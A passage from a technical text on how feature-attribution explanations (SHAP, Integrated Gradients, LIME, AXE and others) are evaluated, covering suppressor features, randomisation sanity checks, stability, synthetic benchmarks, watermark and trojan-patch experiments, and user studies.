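Every version marks $X_2$ as important, although $X_2$ is independent of $Y$. Filling in $X_2$ more realistically doesn't change this. The best guess of $X_2$ from $X_1$ is $\tanh(X_1) - X_1$, which makes the sum $\tanh(X_1)$. This has the same sign as $X_1$, so the accuracy is again 84%.

The test is right if "important" means useful for prediction, because a hospital that stopped recording $X_2$ would make wrong predictions for 16% of its patients. But $X_2$ is not associated with the disease, so a researcher who took "important" to mean associated with the target would look for a relation that doesn't exist.

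The order of removal also matters. Suppose a third feature, $X_3$, agrees with $Y$ 60% of the time and is otherwise unrelated to the first two. The full model doesn't need it. One explanation ranks the features by their association with $Y$, in the order $X_1, X_3, X_2$. Another ranks the suppressor second, in the order $X_1, X_2, X_3$. Training a new model after each removal gives these accuracies.

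| Features removed | Ranked by association | Suppressor ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| Most important one | 60% | 60% |
| Most important two | 50% | 60% |
| Least important one | 85% | 100% |
| Least important two | 84% | 84% |

Removing the most important features should lower the accuracy. The first explanation does better on this test because a suppressor is useless once the feature it corrects is gone. Removing the least important features should do little harm, and the second explanation does better on that test. The bias towards suppressors therefore exists when features are removed one at a time or from the bottom of the ranking, but not in every removal test.

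No refinement of these tests can recover the causal structure. In the two-coin example, removing the second feature and retraining lowers the accuracy from 100% to 50%, whether that feature is a joint cause of the target or a suppressor.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a weaker requirement. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. They checked this in two ways:

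- They replaced the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down.
- They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradients changed when the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones, as did the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same heatmaps with either set of weights. Its heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

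How much randomising a network's weights changed its Integrated Gradients heatmaps depended on the measure of similarity. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, but the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once. With a black baseline, the method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so black pixels score zero whatever the weights are. Someone who judged these heatmaps by eye could mistake a network with random weights for a trained one.

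Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the results depend on the images. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a random network and a trained one might both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld drew a causal graph in which the task is a common cause of the trained model and the image, and concluded that the task confounds the comparison.

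They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of each image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed, as did ordinary gradients.

"Confounding" is a loose description, because the tester intervenes directly by replacing the weights. But the experiments show that the effect of the weights on a heatmap depends on the task, so a failure on digits doesn't prove that a method always ignores the model. The evidence consists of example heatmaps, which are open to the errors of visual judgement that Adebayo and colleagues warned about. The dispute continued with *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022),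 which criticises the version of the test that starts from the output layer.

Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. The suppressor example supports this conclusion. The gradient of $X_1 + X_2$ is $(1, 1)$, and random weights would give a different gradient, so the gradient method passes the test even though it gives the suppressor as much credit as the informative feature.

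### Agreement and stability

Another approach is to compare explanations with one another. Krishna and colleagues called the conflict between attribution methods the disagreement problem. They measured it with metrics such as feature agreement, the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, the share that also hold the same position. If one explanation's top features are, in order, glucose, body mass index and age, and another's are body mass index, glucose and insulin, their feature agreement is ⅔ and their rank agreement is 0.

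Rawal and colleagues show how much attributions can differ between methods for one patient whom a neural network classified as diabetic. The gradient ranked a measure of family history first, while SHAP ranked glucose first. Body mass index counted against diabetes according to SHAP, but in favour of it according to LIME and Integrated Gradients.

Disagreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. A gradient measures the effect of a small change and a Shapley value measures a difference from the average, so both can be right. Agreement doesn't prove that two methods are correct either, since they may treat correlated features in the same misleading way.

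A single method can also give different explanations for the same prediction. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same model's predictions five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background examples to supply the missing features. For one rejected loan applicant, the main reasons in the first run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, they were savings, checking account and credit history.

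They repeated this with five types of model and four datasets. The least stable results came from FT-Transformer, a neural network, on a large credit dataset, where 42.9% of pairs of runs ranked different features first. Choosing the background examples more carefully lowered this only to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the top-ranked feature stayed the same about 96% of the time. Attributions for confident predictions were not reliably more stable.

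The usual distance between attribution vectors did not detect the problem because the scores changed little. Even a small change can reorder features with similar scores. In a linear model, for example, a feature's marginal Shapley value depends on the feature's average in the background sample. With 100 random patients, that average typically differs from the population average by a tenth of the feature's standard deviation.

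Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how much of a ranking an analyst can rely on. They explain the same example 50 times and estimate the distribution $p_i$ of each feature's scores. For two features, they calculate

$$d(p_i, p_j) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p_i, p_j)}{\int \max(p_i, p_j)},$$

which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. The ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that all differ from one another by at least a chosen threshold.

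Conti and colleagues found that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME on 50 examples from each of four datasets. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. The apparent conflict with Hwang and colleagues may come from the background sample. Hwang and colleagues drew a new one for each run, while Conti and colleagues probably kept theirs fixed, since their scores barely varied. Fixing the sample removes the visible variation, but the scores still depend on which sample was used.

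A stable answer can therefore be wrong. Hwang and colleagues found this when they replaced the background sample with a few cluster averages, a common way to save time. Repeated runs then agreed much more closely. But for a decision tree on the large credit dataset, 89% of the explanations had top-three features that differed substantially from those computed with the full training data, compared with 6% for random samples. The cluster averages had changed the value function, so the runs agreed on attributions for a different function.

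Conti and colleagues prove that $d$ approaches 1 for a method whose scores settle on the correct values, provided that these values differ from one another. The same is true of a method that settles on wrong values. For example, a program that gave every patient the same list of scores would be perfectly stable but useless.

### AXE and equally accurate models

Rawal and colleagues introduced AXE in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025). It judges an explanation by whether its top features are enough to predict the model's output, in four steps:

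1. For one example, it takes the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores.
2. It finds the $k$ real examples that are most similar on those features alone.
3. It uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to guess the model's output for the example.
4. It repeats this for every example and reports how often the guess was right.

An analyst should exclude the example itself from its neighbours, a step the published algorithm doesn't specify. Otherwise, with $k = 1$, almost any explanation would get a perfect score.

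The argument for AXE concerns Rashomon sets, which are sets of equally accurate models. These models can rely on different features, and a company might use explanations to choose among them. Rawal and colleagues therefore argue that an evaluation should reward explanations that reveal these differences. Their example is two linear models with similar predictions, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. A test that treats these weights as the right answer but compares only their order and sign would give the same explanations full marks for both models.

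This shows that such tests are coarse, but so is AXE. It ignores the signs and sizes of the attributions and the order of the top $n$ features. If $n$ equals the total number of features, every explanation gets the same score.

AXE's main advantage is that it uses only real examples. A developer can fool deletion tests, as well as LIME and SHAP, by changing how the model behaves on artificial inputs, but this doesn't affect AXE. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected this kind of deception every time.

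Their further claim, that AXE can determine when a model uses a protected attribute, is too strong. In the earlier example of a lender whose model used only postcode, an explanation that named postcode would score 100% with $n = 1$, and one that named ethnicity would score 90%, because 90% of each ethnic group lived in one half of the city. If the groups lived in entirely separate areas, both explanations would score 100%. AXE uses only a model's outputs for real examples, so two models that agree on all of those examples get identical results, whatever features they use.

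The suppressor example gives a mixed result. The table assumes plenty of data and uses the same three features, with a model that always outputs $Y$.

| Top features in the explanation | AXE score |
|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 84% |
| $X_2$ | 50% |
| $X_1$ and $X_3$ | 85% |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 100% |

With $n = 1$, AXE doesn't have this problem, because the suppressor alone carries no information about the output. With $n = 2$, the explanation that includes the suppressor scores higher than the one that includes a feature associated with the target. Using only $n = 1$ isn't a solution, because each coin in the two-coin example would then score 50%, even though the model's output depends on both.

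The score of 100% is correct for AXE's own purpose. A person who knows $X_1$ and $X_2$ can predict all of the model's outputs, while a person who knows $X_3$ instead of $X_2$ would get 15% of them wrong. But a high AXE score is not evidence that each of the top features is related to the target.

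## Evaluating attributions against known answers and in human use

Researchers can avoid the weaknesses of removal tests and AXE by constructing problems with known answers. They can generate the data, so they know which features carry information about the target, or build the model, so they know what each feature contributes to the output.

### Known data

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated sets of 40,000 small images containing T-shaped and L-shaped figures on a noisy background. There were four tasks:

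- Linear. One class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- Multiplicative. The figures are the same, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
- Moving. The T or L appears at a random position and rotation.
- Exclusive-or. Every image contains both figures, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign.

Only the figures carry information about the class, so any score outside them counts as an error. One measure is the share of the total absolute score that falls on the figures.

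In one version, the researchers smoothed the background noise, so that neighbouring pixels became correlated. The noise in a pixel beside a figure can therefore be used to estimate some of the noise covering the figure. A model can use that pixel to subtract this noise, which makes the pixel a suppressor.

One study tested 16 attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. Explanations were usually worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. With smoothed noise, an edge detector that never uses the model beat nearly every method on the moving and exclusive-or tasks. No method was best overall, and networks with similar accuracy could get very different explanations.

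Suppressors may not account for the whole decline. Clark and colleagues set the strength of the figures separately for each background so that the models could learn the task. In the multiplicative task, the figures had a weight of 0.64 with independent noise but 0.04 with smoothed noise, which also made them much harder to see there. Only the exclusive-or task used the same weight for both. The edge detector also had an advantage, because it finds sharp figures on a smooth background.

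Gjølbye and colleagues later ran PatternLocal on these images. It clearly beat the other attribution methods on the moving and exclusive-or tasks, but with smoothed noise it was no better than edge detectors at finding moving figures. The edge detectors failed on example brain scans with artificial lesions, which have less distinct edges. However, the researchers tuned the attribution methods' settings to bring the scores close to the known answer, which a doctor with real scans can't do.

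*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether the problem shrinks when the analyst first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated. The earlier example, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, shows why this may not be enough. Suppose $Y$ and $X_2$ are independent with variance 1. If we keep $X_2$ and subtract from $X_1$ the part that $X_2$ predicts, the new first feature is $X_1 + X_2 = Y$. Predicting $Y$ then requires only this feature, and the suppressor gets a weight of zero. If we instead keep $X_1$ and replace $X_2$ with $X_2 + \tfrac12 X_1$, the features are also uncorrelated, but predicting $Y$ requires both, and they account for equal shares of the output's variance. The analyst has to know which feature is the suppressor to choose the first transformation.

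### Known models

A network trained on images with known figures may use only part of them, or solve the task another way. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from synthetic data can be trusted only for handcrafted models, because equally accurate models can rely on different features.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 models as random formulas, such as

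$$F(x) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1}.$$

The value of each term is its true contribution to the output. Attribution methods give one score per feature, so the researchers grouped terms that share features and compared each group's total value with the total score of its features. For $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, they would compare the first feature's score with $x_1$ and the sum of the other two scores with $2x_2x_3$.

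They also trained additive models on real data. The table gives the average cosine distance between the scores and the true contributions, which is 0 if the two point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values.

| Model | Partial dependence | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, additive curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
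| Boston house prices, additive neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Handwritten digits, additive convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP does well on this test largely because of how Shapley values and the correct answers are defined. In an additive model without interactions, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its contribution minus the average contribution, and the test adds that average back, so an exact calculation would have no error. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse, but SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, which share credit among correlated features. This is an error under the test's definition of a correct answer, though other definitions intend it.

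On the random formulas, every method became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew. LIME seemed to improve with more features only because it failed to explain many of the models and succeeded on the simpler ones. A method's scores could add up to a good prediction of the output and still be inaccurate for individual features.

### Opposite marks for the same explanation

The two kinds of test can give completely different results when a feature is a suppressor. Let $X_1 = Y - X_2$ again, with the model $f = X_1 + X_2$, and consider an example with $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$. Then $X_1 = -1$, so the two terms contribute $-1$ and $2$ to the output of 1, and these are also the marginal Shapley values. The pattern method, which uses each feature's covariance with the output, gives 1 and 0.

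| Scores for $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Share of absolute score on the informative feature | Cosine distance from the model's contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley: −1 and 2 | 33% | 0 |
| Pattern method: 1 and 0 | 100% | 1.45 |

The explanation that is perfect by one standard is very poor by the other. Both standards are valid, but they test for different things, namely which features are related to the target and what the formula adds up.

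Some benchmarks assume that the two standards agree. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It argues that highlighting the background must be an error because the background doesn't predict the class. It also assumes that the model's decision depends on the shapes alone. A network that used the background to remove noise from a shape would violate this assumption.

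Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the two standards and choose the model's behaviour. They build on an earlier benchmark of artificial birds, in which a program can remove a beak or a wing without leaving a hole in the picture. The true importance of a part is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j).$$

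They extend this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. The approach avoids the unnatural inputs that removal tests create, but it still requires choices about how to define importance. If a network recognises a bird from either its beak or its wings, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. Shapley values would give each part half the credit.

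The result also depends on how the program removes a part. In the suppressor example, setting only the entry for $X_2$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to −1, so its importance is 2. If the simulator sets $X_2$ to 0 and then regenerates $X_1$, $X_1$ becomes 1, the output stays at 1 and the importance is 0. Even with a perfect simulator, the researcher has to decide whether to intervene on the model's inputs or on the simulated world.

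### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The watermark experiment mentioned earlier tested what drives attributions in ordinary photographs. In the confounded setting, most of the watermarks were on dogs. In the balanced setting, they were equally common on cats and dogs, so they could act only as suppressors. In the third setting, the training pictures had no watermarks. Clark and colleagues trained 25 convolutional networks per setting, using five random splits of 9,600 pictures and five random starting points. The next table shows how well the networks ranked new pictures, measured as the percentage of cat–dog pairs in which the dog got the higher score for "dog".

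| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Networks trained on confounded pictures did much worse once the watermark stopped indicating a dog, which shows that they relied on it. Networks trained on balanced pictures performed about equally well on all three tests.

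To compare attributions, the researchers used each test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. If attributions reflect what a network has learned about the class, this ratio should be highest in the confounded setting. If they mainly reflect suppression, it should be clearly higher in the balanced setting than in the third. If novelty matters most, attributions should highlight the watermark only for networks trained without watermarks, and if visual salience does, they should highlight it for all networks.

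The ratio was about 2 with a watermark and 1 without, regardless of training. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains, for the confounded and balanced networks only.

| Method | Watermark present in the test picture | Watermark informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε rule | 70% | 3% |
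| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ rule | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector | 39% | 0% |

The watermark received the highest attribution scores in networks trained without watermarks, so novelty also plays some part. Those scores may be partly correct, because adding watermarks did make these networks less accurate. The comparison between the confounded and balanced networks is better evidence, because their attributions were nearly the same even though only the confounded networks depended heavily on the watermark to recognise dogs.

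A developer looking for shortcuts needs to tell these networks apart, and the attributions would hardly help her. Someone who wants attributions to describe the model's arithmetic could reply that a balanced network may need the watermarked pixels to subtract the watermark. A direct check would be to add the watermark to one picture, measure how much each network's output changes, and compare that change with the scores.

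The researchers then reversed the colour encoding, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the ε rule now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, as did Integrated Gradients in two of the three settings. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave it more importance.

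The choice of baseline can explain such a reversal. Suppose a linear model gives a pixel a weight of 1, and the pixel has a brightness of 0.9. With a baseline of 0, its Integrated Gradients score is 0.9. In the reversed encoding, the pixel's value is 0.1 and a model with identical outputs gives it a weight of −1, so the score is −0.1. The scores differ because a baseline of 0 means black in the first encoding and white in the second. Each score is correct for its own baseline, but it is a mistake to read the size of either as the pixel's importance to the decision.

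In a second experiment, the researchers changed the overall brightness of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. For one set of networks, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. These networks' score on the same ranking measure fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when brightness no longer indicated the class. All the attribution methods except Deconvolution gave more importance to the lightness values in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvolution responded to brightness changes only for networks that had learned to rely on them.

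Clark and colleagues tested one type of network in each experiment, with the methods' default settings, so the results may not carry over to other models, or to tables and text. But the results weaken a common argument from examples. The researchers who found the copyright tag on horse pictures used the same αβ rule with the same settings. The tag might have been bright in their heatmaps even if the classifier had ignored it, so their edited pictures are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps.

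### Planted triggers

A developer can also run a trojan test, in which she trains a network to give a certain wrong label whenever a small patch appears in the picture. A good attribution for that label should highlight the patch. Because the patch changes the prediction, the test doesn't depend on guessing what the network learned.

When researchers tested 16 attribution methods on such a network in 2023, most of them usually came closer to the true patch than an edge detector did, but all except one nearly always did worse than a blank map that scores every pixel zero. The comparison with the edge detector is more informative, because a map that clearly shows the patch can still have a larger error than a blank one. Suppose the patch covers 1% of the picture, and the error is the average difference from a map that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. A blank map has an error of 0.01. A map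 that scores every patch pixel 1 and every other pixel 0.02 has an error of about 0.02, twice as large.

Critics at the time asked whether a developer can learn anything from attributions that she couldn't learn by looking at how the model handles ordinary test examples. A trojan test can't settle this unless some developers search for the patch without attributions.

Metrics have replaced some of the anecdotal evidence used to evaluate explanation methods, but the change has not been entirely for the better. In 2023, Clark and colleagues cited a survey in which one in three papers on explanation methods offered only anecdotal evidence. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a more recent review that counted over 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families. They also report that studies of the metrics found many to be unreliable. With so many metrics available, a researcher can probably find one that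 favours her method.

### Whether scores help people

An attribution score could be correct and still not help the person who reads it. One test is to ask people to predict what a model will output for new examples, but they can often do this without understanding the model. If a classifier recognises 90% of animals correctly, anyone who can name the animals will predict its output correctly 90% of the time. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) avoids this problem by using a set of pictures, exactly half of which the classifier labels correctly. A participant who only names the animals is then right 50% of the time, so a higher result shows some understanding of the classifier's rules.

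Studies of whether explanations improve people's decisions need a control group that receives the model's advice without an explanation. Suppose people judge 60% of loan applications correctly alone, 75% with a model's advice, and 75% with the advice and an explanation. The explanation has not improved accuracy, but a study without the advice-only group would find an improvement of 15 percentage points. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) includes this group in an online experiment that compares no assistance, advice alone, and advice with one of four types of explanation, including feature scores.

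In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) review earlier experiments in which explanations made decisions worse, reduced people's ability to notice a model's mistakes, or confused them. They argue that the reasons given for these results were mostly guesses, so they set out to observe how people reason with attribution scores.

In one study, 20 university students thought aloud while predicting a model's output from five features, such as the alcohol and sulphate content of a wine. In each trial with an explanation, the students made one prediction before seeing it and another with it. The explanations showed either signed attributions or only the size of the positive ones.

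Students who saw signed attributions all added up the bars for each label, often looking only at the longest, and chose the label with the larger total. For a method such as SHAP, this strategy is almost certain to work because the scores sum to the output minus the average output. But it requires no understanding of the model, since a student could do it with the feature names covered up. Predictions made without the explanation therefore better measure what people have learned, and the students had to rely on remembered examples to make them.

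Some students who saw only positive scores looked up the values of the most important features and recalled similar cases. Others ignored the values and looked for patterns in the scores alone, for instance by choosing one label whenever vinegar taint had a higher score than alcohol. Such rules fail because a feature's importance depends on its value. One student stopped using the scores because they had led to wrong predictions.

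Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into computer models of human reasoning, with limits on memory and attention. In a larger study, the models matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning models did. The think-aloud study had few participants, all undergraduates, so it can identify strategies but can't show how common they are among doctors or loan officers.

We don't yet know how often people read the scores as causes. The students did infer directions of influence, such as that high sulphates favour one label. But their task was to predict a program's output, so we can't tell from their remarks whether they thought adding sulphates would improve a wine. Haufe and colleagues show that researchers have encouraged causal readings, for example by suggesting that a rejected loan applicant could learn from explanations what to change. This is evidence of what researchers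 recommend in published papers, but we would need an experiment to learn what readers conclude.

Expert judgment doesn't settle whether an explanation is correct either. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a real pattern that no expert knows about, and that experts may hold false beliefs. A radiologist may approve of a heatmap only because it highlights what she expected.

### A test for the four views

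The four views on attribution concern different questions, so we can't use one overall grade to choose between them. It would be fairer to test a method by choosing a question and constructing two cases with different answers. The method passes if its scores differ between the cases in a way that reveals the answer. The examples so far include four such pairs, and the table shows which approaches can distinguish the cases in each pair when the calculations are exact.

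| Question and pair of cases | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values | Causal Shapley values with the true graph | Running the model on changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which input does the model use? Two features are always equal, and the model uses the first or the second. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does salt reveal anything about the output? The model uses only blood pressure, which is correlated with salt or independent of it. | No | Yes | Only if the correlation arises because salt affects blood pressure | No |
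| Would eating less salt change the output? Salt raises blood pressure, or an unrecorded habit affects both. | No | No | Yes | No |
| Would a little more sleep raise the output? It rises or falls with sleep, and the patient's score is 1 in both cases. | No | No | No | Yes |

No column contains four passes. The third row makes causal Shapley values look better than they would in practice, because the method is given the true graph. The test should therefore include a version in which the method must learn the graph from data. If salt and blood pressure are normally distributed and the data are the same in both cases, no learning algorithm can do better than chance at identifying the graph.

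Testing attributions on questions about the target requires separate pairs of test cases. In the two-coin example, the second coin is a joint cause of the target in one case and a suppressor in the other. Causal Shapley values of the model's output are ¼ for each coin in both cases, whereas the cc-Shapley value for the second coin is ¼ when it is a joint cause and 0 when it is a suppressor.

Researchers could give the same pairs to people. Each participant would see the scores from one randomly chosen case and answer three questions about salt: whether changing the entry would change the output, whether salt intake helps predict strokes, and whether eating less salt would prevent them. Conditional Shapley values are 2 for salt and 4 for blood pressure in both versions of the third pair, so participants could not answer the last question from the scores. If most of them said that eating less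 salt would prevent strokes, and a control group who saw no scores did not, that would be direct evidence that people read attributions as causes.
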